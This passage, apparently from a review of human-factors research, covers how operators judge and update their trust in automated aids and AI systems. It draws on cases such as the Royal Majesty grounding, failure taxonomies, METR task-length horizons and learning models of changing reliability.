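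Questions about reliability are harder to score. The simulator's data show whether a particular label was right, but a controller can have good reason to judge a label "likely to be right" even if it turns out to be wrong. The experimenter could instead measure the aid's accuracy in each kind of weather beforehand by running it on several thousand recorded pairs from each. At each stop, the controller would estimate the percentage chance that the current label is right. Her average error would show her calibration, and the difference between her estimates in settled weather and near storms would show her resolution. The questions might also change what they measure, since a controller who has answered several about the aid's data sources will probably check those sources more often.

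Research on trust has had a similar gap. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), most studies have measured trust only once, with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. They identified more than two dozen factors that affect trust, including age, culture, reliability and workload, but showed little about how trust rises or falls from moment to moment. A controller who distrusted the aid during the storm and trusted it again afterwards might give the same final rating as one whose trust never changed.

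### Does more automation lower awareness?

According to Endsley's conundrum, operators lose awareness as automation takes over more of a task. The degree of automation describes how much of the task is automated and how far the automation extends through four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The controller's aid has a higher degree of automation in advisory mode than in detection mode.

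An early experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) found part of the predicted effect. People made navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system, whose role ranged from none to making every decision alone. Those who had worked under full automation understood the situation less well and were slower when the system failed, although they had perceived the facts just as well as the others. They seem to have seen the information without working out what it meant, because the automation gave them no reason to.

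*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments on whether an aid's effects depend on its degree of automation, meaning how it divides the work with its operator, and on how much experience the operator has had with it. Experience matters because a person who has never seen an aid fail may use it very differently from someone who has.

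Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine conditions and had less work to do, but they performed worse when the automation failed, and their situation awareness was lower. Wickens and others call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. These declines were most likely to appear once automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. The controller's aid begins to select actions when she switches it from detection to advisory mode.

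Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks that volunteers learned shortly beforehand. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that it applied to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported on licensed nuclear power plant operators in a realistic simulator. They did not find the expected trade-off and concluded that designers should not assume it occurs in complex work.

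Professionals might escape the effect because they have years of training on the plant, follow procedures that require them to check it, and work in crews whose other members may not share one person's lapse. They also have many sources of information besides the automation, whereas a student in a laboratory who stops following the task may have no other source.

Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. The effect appears when automation fails after people have come to depend on it, so a test has to create that dependence and then a failure that exposes it. Null results of this kind are also hard to interpret more generally, because licensed operators are scarce and expensive to recruit, so studies of them tend to be small and can easily miss a moderate effect. Conversely, the laboratory studies may have found a real effect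 that training and teamwork largely remove.

Endsley had already defended the underlying idea in *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design* (2018), part of a journal debate in which Jamieson and Skraaning had argued for abandoning levels of automation as a design guide. She answered that designers have to decide how much of each task to automate, and that research shows the decision affects workload and awareness. Her argument is persuasive, but it doesn't establish that awareness always falls as automation rises, which is the claim the experiments with professionals address.

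The 2014 result gives an operator such as the controller reason to be cautious about advisory mode, particularly while she is new to it. The nuclear results, however, are a reason not to assume that she will lose awareness in that mode no matter how she is trained. Her employer would have to measure the size of the effect in her own control room, using questions about the aid as well as the traffic.

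### Labels or explanations

Some critics object to the terms of this debate. Sidney Dekker and David Woods (2002) and Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) argued that human factors researchers had treated everyday notions as scientific ones. Dekker and Hollnagel called these notions folk models. They argued that saying a crew ran aground because it lost situation awareness only replaces one label with another and identifies no mechanism. Such explanations are also hard to prove wrong, and people stretch them to cover very different events.

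The most damaging criticism of situation awareness is that the concept is circular. An investigator sees that a crew missed a warning and concludes that its awareness was poor, but his only evidence is the missed warning. "Overtrust" is circular in the same way if the only evidence for it is that somebody relied on an aid that turned out to be wrong.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation are "viable, empirically supported cognitive engineering constructs". They denied that the concepts are unfalsifiable, citing the many experiments that measure them through behaviour, physiology and ratings. They also stressed that awareness is distinct from performance. An operator with poor awareness may perform well while the automation works, and this lack of awareness will show only when something unexpected happens. Distinguishing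 the concepts also helps in choosing a remedy, since an overloaded controller needs less to do, while one who has misunderstood the aid's mode needs a better display or more training.

Lee and See discuss a result that partly supports each side. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used a questionnaire to measure people's tendency towards complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. The scale's name would lead readers to expect the opposite. The concept was testable, because its prediction could fail and did, but the word "complacent" would have misled an investigator who used it to explain a missed failure.

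The critics' argument is strongest against accident reports, where usually nobody measured the crew's awareness or trust before things went wrong. It is much weaker against experiments in which researchers freeze the simulation, record what the operator knows and only then let the aid fail, because the measurement could turn out to predict nothing. Saying that the controller "did not know that the aid projects flights straight through storms" explains more than saying that she "lost awareness of the aid", because somebody can check the first claim by asking her.

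## Signs that an aid is about to perform badly

To judge how far to rely on an aid at a given moment, an operator needs cues as well as the aid's past record. Cues are things she can observe that suggest the aid is more or less likely to make an error. An ideal cue would appear early and seldom mislead, but early cues tend to be vague.

A storm is a vague cue for the controller. On the figures used so far, 5.6 of every 100 labels are wrong, and 4 of those 5.6 (71%) are near storms. She can see a storm on a forecast hours ahead, which helps her decide where to look, but it is weak grounds for rejecting a label because 80% of the labels near storms are right. A pilot's turn off the planned route is more specific, since the aid is wrong on 55% of the pairs in which a pilot turns. A turn therefore helps her decide which labels to reject, although turns accompany only 59% of the aid's errors and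 she may not hear of one until the pilot asks for it.

### What to look for

The earliest warning is usually that conditions are going to fall outside the range the aid was designed for. If designers tested a conflict detector only on aircraft flying their planned routes, a morning forecast of afternoon storms warns controllers that it may perform badly, because aircraft will leave those routes to avoid the storms. Such warnings are often false alarms, since many aids work tolerably well beyond the range their designers tested. They also depend on somebody knowing where that range ends, and the developer of a language model used to review contracts may be unable to say which kinds it handles badly.

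An aid's inputs can degrade or go missing before its output goes wrong, though sometimes only seconds before. On a Turkish Airlines flight into Amsterdam in 2009, a faulty radio altimeter gave a height of −8 feet when the Boeing 737 was at about 2,000 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, relied on that reading and cut the power as if the aircraft were touching down. A second altimeter was working correctly, and the pilots' displays showed the speed falling, but the crew reacted too late and nine people died. A lost input is a more reliable warning than bad weather because the aid depends on it directly, although an aid with a spare sensor may be unaffected. The greater danger is that the operator misses the warning because the output still looks normal.

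A person can recognize an unusually hard or rare case when it arrives, before the aid has answered. A radiologist can see that a patient has had surgery that few patients have, and can expect diagnostic software to do worse on the scan. How often this sign misleads depends on whether the aid does badly on the same cases that the person finds hard. The 2026 experiment by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gives a rough idea for a language model. Calculating from their results, GPT-5-mini was right on about 82% of the questions that the human majority got right and 56% of those the majority got wrong. Human difficulty was therefore a real cue, but the model still got more than half of the hard questions right. A person who finds a question easy may also be wrong about it.

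Disagreement with an independent source comes later, because the aid must first produce something to disagree with. It doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Suppose that the controller judges a pair for herself, with her usual 90% accuracy, and that her errors are independent of the aid's. If she and the aid disagree near a storm, the probability that the aid is the one in error is

(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

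In settled weather, where the aid is wrong only 2% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.16. A disagreement that is good evidence against the aid in a storm is therefore poor evidence on a calm day, so she has to take the weather into account. If the two sources share a fault, they may also agree when both are wrong.

Odd behaviour or an unexpected mode is usually the last cue to appear, and the failure may already have begun. A heading that makes no sense or a contract summary that cites a clause the contract doesn't contain is strong evidence of trouble. Behaviour that is merely surprising is weaker evidence, because an aid can look broken when it is working correctly in a mode the operator has forgotten. Automation can also hide signs of trouble. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus leaked fuel over the Atlantic while an automatic transfer from a tail tank topped up the leaking side, which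 delayed the fuel imbalance warning.

Nobody has published a general error rate for each kind of cue, and there probably couldn't be one, since the rate depends on the aid and where people use it. An employer could work out local rates from logs by counting how often the aid was wrong with and without the cue.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had nearly every kind of cue. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes what failed and when.

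About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995, its satellite receiver lost its signal because the cable had separated far enough from the antenna to interrupt it. The cable ran openly across the roof of the bridge, where people could kick it or trip over it. The receiver switched to dead reckoning and marked its data as invalid from then on, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read those marks. The autopilot went on treating the positions as satellite fixes and stopped correcting for wind and current. The radar map continued to show the ship on its intended track.

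The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. It kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed from that estimate by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both devices calculated the position from the same compass and speed log. Their results matched almost exactly, so the alarm did not sound while the ship drifted.

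A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and would have shown the error. The error was about 17 miles after some 33 hours, or about half a mile an hour if it grew steadily. The navigator expected the two systems to differ by up to a mile near Bermuda, so a comparison in the first two hours would have looked normal. By midnight the gap would have been more than five miles. The chief officer testified that he compared the systems at 5 and 6 p.m. the next day and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the ship's actual position, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The second officer said he regarded Loran-C as a backup and did not use it to verify the satellite position.

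The other cues came mostly in the last four hours.

| Time | Cue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, about 12:52 | The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters SOL and DR | Officers read positions off the same screen every hour and testified that they did not see the letters |
| 10 June, about 18:45 | A radar target appeared where the chief officer expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes; sun glare hid it from view | He took it for that buoy and later told the master that the ship had passed it |
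| About 20:30 | Lookouts saw a yellow light and then several high red lights to port | The second officer acknowledged them and did nothing more |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat radioed a cruise ship and gave a position far west of the lanes | Nobody established whether the second officer heard it |
| By 21:45 | The second buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the master that he had seen it |
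| Last hour | The water under the keel was in places less than 3 metres deep | The depth alarm, still at its harbour setting of zero, did not sound |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged it, and the ship sailed through |
| About 22:20 | The ship veered and heeled | The second officer took manual control; the ship grounded at 22:25 |

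The radar target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, too far away to be normally visible from the lanes. With the depth alarm at its usual 3 metres, the second officer might have had as much as 40 minutes' warning. He had also set the only radar in use to a range of 6 miles, when a range of 12 miles would have shown him the island.

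The officers had learned from past failures what to expect, and this one looked different. When satellite reception had been poor before, the map had jumped about on the screen and the loud alarm had usually sounded. The receiver had also shown the letters SOL and DR, which the officers understood, but it was in the chart room behind the main console, while the alarm and the map were hard to miss. The NTSB suggests that the officers came to rely on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, instead of the letters. On this voyage the map was steady and no alarm sounded, so they probably saw no reason to doubt the position.

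They then used that position to interpret the evidence that should have corrected it. The chief officer identified the radar target from where the aid placed the ship. The second officer told the master that he had seen the second buoy. He later explained that he had said so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and perhaps the radar had failed to reflect the buoy. The master required an hourly position on a paper chart, but this was not an independent check because the officers copied the coordinates from the same receiver. His questions about the buoys were a better check, but the answers misled him.

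The crew's failure to act on any single cue is understandable. The satellite system had been reliable for more than three years, and a buoy may fail to show on radar. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not answer the fishing boat, whose message conveyed no urgency and came among conversation in Portuguese. Together, though, the cues were much stronger evidence that the ship was off course. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds against being miles off course were 1,000 to 1 at the start of the watch, and that each cue was ten times as likely if the ship was off course as if it was not. One cue reduces the odds to 100 to 1 against. Three independent cues make them even, and a fourth makes it ten times as likely that the ship is off course as that it is not. An officer who explains away each cue and returns to his original confidence never concludes that the ship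 is probably off course.

Training and layout made this mistake more likely. The second officer had joined the ship on 1 May and learned the bridge system by working alongside colleagues for three weeks in routine conditions, so he had probably had little practice with malfunctions. The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as a cause, along with the cruise line's poor training, flaws in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues.

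### How the type of failure affects the cues

Saying that the automation "failed" on the *Royal Majesty* leaves out most of what happened, since the autopilot did what its designers had programmed it to do. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, who had earlier questioned the lumberjack effect, took up this problem in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023). They argued that researchers had defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about how people respond to it. After reviewing three aviation events, they proposed a taxonomy with three main categories:

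- Elementary automation failures are losses of function within the automation itself, through a programming error, broken hardware or a loss of power.
- Systemic automation failures arise in what the automation depends on or in how its parts work together. A sensor may supply false data, two automatic systems may act against each other, or the automation may work as intended in conditions for which nobody designed it.
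- Human-automation interaction breakdowns come from a poor fit between the design and the people using it, such as hidden modes or misleading advice.

A separate category covers human and organisational slips and misconceptions, such as accidentally switching automation off or working with it after inadequate training.

The cues an operator can hope for depend partly on where the failure falls in the taxonomy. A circuit that burns out may give no warning. A systemic failure usually has a cause outside the automation, such as a bad sensor or unusual weather, which an attentive operator might find in advance. In an interaction breakdown, the cue may exist where the operator can't see it. The *Royal Majesty* case included failures from every category: a cable connection broke, the autopilot accepted invalid data, the main console did not show the change of mode, and somebody left the depth alarm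 at its harbour setting.

The categories overlap, however. If a conflict detector misses a conflict through faulty logic, the miss could count as an elementary failure or, because it gives the controller misleading advice, as an interaction breakdown. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that they sort failures by mechanism, and that two mechanisms can affect an operator in the same way. This is reasonable for designing experiments but less useful to an operator, who sees only the effects. They have revised the taxonomy in response to other researchers and accept that nobody has yet shown that people respond differently to each category.

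*Framing Automation and Human Error* proposes a complementary classification of failures, with four main classes based on how people and automation interact. It draws on the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between acting by practised skill, by rule and by reasoning from knowledge. A basic failure, such as a dead sensor, resembles a lapse in skill. A design-induced failure resembles applying a rule where it doesn't fit, as when the autothrottle at Amsterdam followed its landing rule at 2,000 feet. The comparison works less well for the other two classes, which involve poor coordination between several systems or between the automation and its operator.

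### Experiments that leave out the cues

In most laboratory experiments on automation, failures come without warning signs because the experimenter fixes their number and places them at random. For example, a simulated detector of conflicts between aircraft might miss one conflict in ten, with no storm, lost radar or unusual manoeuvre to distinguish the missed conflict from the others.

Such an experiment can't show whether people use context. If failures are independent of everything the participant can see beforehand, then for any cue

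P(aid right | cue) = P(aid right)

and a participant who pays close attention to context learns nothing about the next answer. The best she can do without checking the answer itself is to apply the same policy to every case. If she relies on the aid equally in all conditions, she isn't neglecting the context, because the experimenter has made it useless. Jamieson has acknowledged that some of his own experiments have this limitation.

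Random placement stops participants from guessing the schedule, and it imitates fairly well a component that fails without warning. It suits research on whether people catch an unexpected error, but the results apply poorly to the controller, whose aid fails mostly in weather that she can see.

Research on driving has a related gap. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and sorted 93 failure events using Skraaning and Jamieson's categories. Most events involved automation entering an unexpected or hidden mode, and many of the scenarios were similar. Only two studies used systemic failures, the category in which external conditions and bad inputs matter most. Kanaan and Donmez suggest that convenience and limited resources may be among the reasons, since a realistic chain of sensor faults is harder to build than a sudden request to take over.

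People who divide their attention among several tasks often miss failures of automation whose reliability seems constant. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, told participants how the automation's reliability depended on context. These participants were significantly better at detecting failures in situations where participants in earlier experiments, who were told nothing about reliability, had done badly.

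The result supports telling operators when an aid is likely to fail, as the FAA's design standard requires. It is less conclusive than a single experiment with two randomly assigned groups, because participants in the earlier experiments may have differed in other ways. It also doesn't show whether people would have worked out the context for themselves. Bagheri and Jamieson studied where participants looked as well as what they detected, because people can look at something without noticing it. For example, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* looked at the receiver's screen every hour but did not notice the letters on it.

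A stronger test would make the aid fail mostly under one visible condition, tell half the participants about it, and compare how often each group rejected the aid's output when the condition was present and when it was absent. The difference between the groups would show how much being told helps, and the uninformed group's results would show how much people notice on their own.

### Whether people can predict the errors of learned systems

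The controller can work out her aid's weakness from how it projects flights, but a user of a system that learned from data usually can't do the same, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. That user would need to know which inputs the AI gets right and which it gets wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, called the line between the two the AI's error boundary.

Bansal and colleagues argued that an error boundary is easier to learn when it is simple and consistent. "Wrong when a pilot leaves the planned route" is simple, while "wrong for heavy aircraft descending through strong winds, unless both are on the same airway" is complex. A boundary is consistent if the system always fails on one side of it and never on the other. The controller's aid has a fairly simple boundary but an inconsistent one, since it is still right on 45% of pairs in which a pilot turns.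 In their simulated factory task, people decided whether to accept an AI's recommendations about which objects were defective, and they did better when the boundary was simple and the errors were consistent. This suggests that an AI with slightly lower accuracy could be the better aid if its errors were easier to anticipate.

The experiment used a small set of visible features and an error boundary that the researchers had chosen. Language models accept almost any request, and people judge them partly by habits that work for judging other people. Somebody who can answer a hard question about tax law can probably answer an easy one, but that inference is less safe for a model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people revised their expectations of a model after seeing one of its answers. They found that where mistakes had serious consequences, more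 capable models could do worse on the tasks people chose to use them for. A strong answer made people confident about other questions where the model was unreliable.

People can misjudge a model's accuracy even when they can see its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) had participants read a model's answer with an explanation and estimate the chance that it was correct. Participants tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even though the answers were no more accurate. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the model's own internal probabilities were. Those probabilities contain information that ordinary prose leaves out, but how well people use it depends on how a designer displays it. Fluency is a poor cue to accuracy, though users seem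 to give it weight.

Given these experiments, it is unwise to rely on a general impression of how capable a model is. However, they used general questions and older, less capable models, and they don't rule out that a lawyer could learn one model's weaknesses on one kind of contract.

### Task length as a cue

Task length can help predict whether an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps on its own, will fail. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, which can be very different from the time the model takes.

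In May 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. At 80% success, its horizon was only about 3 hours. Someone who knew only the first figure might be too confident in giving it an eight-hour job.

METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. If the success rate is exactly 50% on 16-hour tasks and 80% on 3-hour tasks, that factor is about 1.8, which implies a success rate of 91% on one-hour tasks and 64% on eight-hour tasks. If the 50% point were 30 hours instead of 16, the estimates would be 89% and 69%. The exact 50% point therefore matters little to someone deciding about a morning's work.

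METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its current set of tasks has too few long ones, so "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound. In June it published newer figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but did not consider them robust. The tasks are also mostly software and related technical work with clearly scorable results, and the same model may have a much shorter horizon on a messy legal dispute.

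Task length is a useful sign because users can estimate it before the work starts. A lawyer who expects a review to take a colleague six hours can divide it into six one-hour parts and check each for errors before the next part builds on it. The whole job is still less reliable than any one part. If each part independently has a 91% chance of success, all six will succeed only about 57% of the time.

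## How people learn that an aid's reliability has changed

Cues such as an approaching storm let an operator expect errors before any occur. Without such a cue, she can find out that an aid has become less reliable only by seeing it make more mistakes. She can learn little from a single mistake, because an aid that is right 90% of the time is still wrong in about one case in ten. She has to judge whether the latest error is one of the usual ones or a sign that the aid has become less reliable.

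How much weight a user should give an error depends on how large a drop in reliability she suspects. If she suspects that an aid's accuracy has dropped from 90% to 50%, each error multiplies the odds of that drop by 5, because an error is five times as likely at 50% accuracy as at 90%. Each correct output multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Five errors and five correct outputs together multiply them by about 165. If she first put the odds at 100 to 1 against the drop, she should now think it slightly more likely than not.

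Smaller falls are much harder to detect. If the aid drops from 90% to 80%, ten typical cases multiply the odds that it has dropped by only 1.6, while 100 multiply them by about 85. If it drops to 85%, even 100 typical cases multiply the odds by only 3.4. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* studies falls of this size, using the first reports of change from 60 people whose aid silently lost 0%, 5% or 10% of its reliability. With at most 100 trials, even a perfect statistician would often miss the smaller loss, so an operator who misses it isn't necessarily careless. People also fall short of a perfect statistician. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that the changes people noticed in a robot's reliability differed from what the probabilities predicted.

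### Three rules for updating an estimate

The simplest statistical approach assumes that the aid has one fixed reliability, which the operator is gradually discovering. If she starts with a uniform prior, meaning that she considers every reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after c correct outputs in n cases her estimate is

r = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

This Bayesian estimate gives every case the same weight, however old it is. A new outcome moves the estimate by 1/(n + 3) of the gap between the two, where n is the number of earlier cases. That fraction is 1/43 after 40 cases and 1/4,003 after 4,000, so a very experienced operator who followed this rule would barely react to a sudden failure.

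The delta rule keeps the size of the step constant:

r ← r + α(outcome − r)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the operator expected. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of that error that she adds to her estimate. An outcome's influence on the estimate halves about every 14 cases when α = 0.05, and in fewer than two when α = 0.4.

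The two-kernel rule keeps two delta-rule estimates of the aid's reliability, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate. The operator normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, because a large gap suggests that the aid's recent record no longer resembles its long-run record.

### Forty good cases and ten bad ones

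Suppose an aid is right in 36 of its first 40 cases. Its reliability then drops to 50% without any announcement, and the operator sees ten more cases. The table compares her estimates after those ten cases with what they would have been if the aid had stayed at 90% and made one chance error. Both delta rules start from 0.90, and their figures after ten cases are averages over the possible sequences of right and wrong outputs.

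| Rule | After 40 cases | After ten more at 50% | After one chance error instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reliability, uniform prior | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Delta rule, α = 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Delta rule, α = 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Only the fast rule has caught up after ten cases, but a single chance error lowers its estimate so sharply that it takes three correct outputs in a row to return to 0.90. When the true reliability is 50%, its estimate averages 0.50 but typically differs from that average by about 0.25.

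The two-kernel rule avoids some of these false alarms. With a threshold of 0.35, one chance error leaves the slow estimate at 0.86 and the fast one at 0.54. The gap of 0.32 is below the threshold, so the operator keeps the slow estimate. If a second error follows immediately, the estimates fall to 0.81 and 0.32, and she switches to the fast one. Two errors within three cases are enough to make her switch. Once reliability has dropped to 50%, she switches within ten cases about nine times in ten. She also switches in a little under half of 40-case runs at 90% reliability, although the next correct output usually ends such a false alarm.

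The rule doesn't settle quickly on the new reliability either. After ten cases at 50%, the average gap between the two estimates is 0.24, which is below the threshold. The operator would therefore often go back to using the slow estimate of about 0.74, and switch to one well below 0.50 after each cluster of errors. Someone following this rule would react strongly to recent errors and still be slow to accept that the aid had changed.

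### Experiments with an aid that identifies ships

Students at the University of Western Australia behaved in much this way. They used a set of rules to classify vessels on a display into six types. After choosing a type, they saw an automated aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be right. Nobody warned them about changes in the aid's reliability, so they had to learn about them from experience.

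*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports two of three experiments in which students estimated an aid's reliability as it changed. A companion article reports the third, in which the changes were smaller. On average, the students' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The most recent outcome strongly affected their estimates. Students who had been through a period of low reliability also gave lower estimates even after the aid had become reliable again.

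Strickland and colleagues (2024) then compared eight models of learning, including the three above, to see which best described the estimates of 240 of these students, who had worked in eight groups. In three others, people recall particular past cases. In a changepoint model, people keep an estimate until it is clearly wrong, then start again from the evidence since the apparent change. The eighth model, used as a baseline, included no learning.

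The two-kernel rule fitted best in seven of the eight groups, after a penalty for its extra parameters. In the eighth group, which started with low reliability, a memory model fitted best because of one student with unusual responses. Without that student, the two-kernel rule fitted best there too. A single delta rule fitted fairly well, but it could not reproduce both the strong effect of the last outcome and the slow drift over dozens of cases. The fixed-reliability model fitted poorly because it gives the last outcome no special weight.

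The averages hide large differences between people. For 83% of students, one model was clearly better than the rest. The table shows how many of these students each of three models described best.

| Group | Aid's reliability | Two-kernel | Changepoint | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% for 40 cases, then 75% for 80 | 42% | 9% | 21% |
| Low | 60% for 40, then 75% for 80 | 37% | 19% | 30% |
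| Start-high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 each | 37% | 37% | 7% |
| Start-low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 each | 22% | 13% | 17% |
| Constant | 75% for 160 | 26% | 4% | 13% |
| Large drop | 90% for 40, 30% for 40, 90% for 80 | 17% | 17% | 4% |
| Medium drop | 90% for 40, 50% for 40, 90% for 80 | 48% | 9% | 26% |
| Small drop | 90% for 40, 70% for 40, 90% for 80 | 21% | 11% | 47% |

The two-kernel rule didn't describe a majority of students in any group. In the small-drop group, nearly half showed no sign of learning, although the aid made 12 errors in 40 cases when they should have expected four. That is strong evidence of a change, so these students either weren't keeping track of the errors or didn't act on them. The experimenters had told everyone in the three drop groups that the aid's past record was 90%, which may have made some of them reluctant to revise their estimate of its reliability.

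The fitted learning rates help explain the lag. Average slow rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 across the groups, and most of the average fast rates ranged from 0.3 to 0.44. At a slow rate of 0.03, an operator who began by expecting the aid to be right 90% of the time would still expect it to be right 62% of the time after 40 cases at 50% reliability.

The students in these experiments were wrong to give so much weight to the last outcome. Each short block had a fixed number of correct outputs, so a correct output made the next one slightly less likely to be correct, yet the students raised their estimates after it. The same habit could help an operator at work, where a broken sensor or a cyberattack may cause several errors in a row.

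The rule describes how students set a slider, which is not enough to conclude that people have two learning processes. The slider went back to 50% before every answer. In earlier research on probability, the slider stayed where participants had left it, and their estimates moved in occasional jumps, as in the changepoint model. The effort of moving the slider may explain some of that difference. The students also had nothing else to do, whereas a busy controller might stop keeping track of the aid altogether.

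### Other accounts of the same learning

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, explain the weight of recent experience with a model of memory rather than a learning rate. In their model, a person stores each use of the aid as a memory of the situation, the choice and the result. Memories fade with time and grow stronger with repetition. When a new case arrives, the person blends the results of similar past cases into an expectation. The researchers compared the model with people searching aerial images for a target. On each trial, people chose between an instant automated pointer that was right 70% of the time and a human commander who was always right but took five seconds. The model's internal estimate of the pointer's reliability was close to people's ratings.

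A person who follows a delta rule with a single estimate applies what she learns from each case to all cases. If the controller from earlier sections did this, ten cases near a storm would on average lower her slow estimate from 98% to 91%, and she would still use the lower figure when the weather settled. If she compared each case only with similar ones, she would keep separate estimates for the two conditions, which would help her rely on the aid selectively. However, each estimate would draw on fewer cases, so she would take longer to notice a real change in the aid's reliability in either condition.

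People may be able to learn more than one thing about an aid at a time. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned from feedback how far to rely on an AI's stated confidence. The researchers modelled this with a delta-type rule that updated two numbers, a general level of trust in the AI and a sensitivity to its confidence. Over successive blocks of trials, participants accepted more of the AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones.

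Researchers have not settled on one model of how people revise their beliefs about an aid. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) compares 18 candidates on ten-trial sequences of people's beliefs about an AI, including models in which people barely change their beliefs or respond differently to successes and failures. Its main models must predict the whole sequence from the AI's results. Prediction is much easier for a model that receives each person's previous answer, because repeating that answer is often nearly right. Differences between people may also be partly predictable. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes three types of trust change and predicts a person's type with 70% accuracy.

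### Why failures move trust more than successes

Many experiments have found that trust in an aid falls further after a failure than it rises after a success. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* measured both effects trial by trial. Each of 75 people completed 40 trials. In each trial, they tried to recognise a picture they had seen before, received a recommendation from an aid, made a final choice and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

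| Person's first answer | Aid | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust fell about three times as far after a failure as it rose after a success. A delta rule with the same learning rate for both outcomes predicts something very similar without assuming a bias against the aid, because an operator who already expects the aid to be right is more surprised by a failure than by a success. Starting from 71, the average of the three groups' final trust ratings, a delta rule with α = 0.06 gives a loss of 4.3 points after a failure and a gain of 1.7 after a success. This match is only suggestive, since a trust rating isn't strictly a probability. Still, a sharp drop in trust after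 a failure is not, by itself, evidence that people judge automation unfairly.

The delta rule cannot explain why the consequences of an error mattered. People who had first answered correctly lost 5.0 points of trust if the aid's bad advice led them to a wrong final answer, but only 3.7 if they ignored it, even though the aid was equally wrong in both cases. An operator who learns this way will trust an aid too much if she happens to catch its errors or they do no harm. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* may have learned in a similar way from earlier satellite failures that they noticed in time.

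Operators' reliance on an aid may also change less than their stated trust in it. Hutchinson and colleagues found that a period of low reliability widened the gap between students' estimates of the aid and how often they accepted its advice. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and report that reliance fell less than stated trust after AI errors. Only one of the six deliberately introduced such errors and measured reliance afterwards, so this finding rests on very little evidence. Still, a manager shouldn't assume that an operator who has started complaining about an aid has stopped following it.

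### Changes during a realistic mission

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports a study of changing reliability in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience each flew four missions against air defences while directing four uncrewed aircraft. In each mission, an aid combined the aircraft's sensor data to judge whether each of five radar emitters was a real target or a decoy. Participants learned the truth after acting on each emitter, and rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout.

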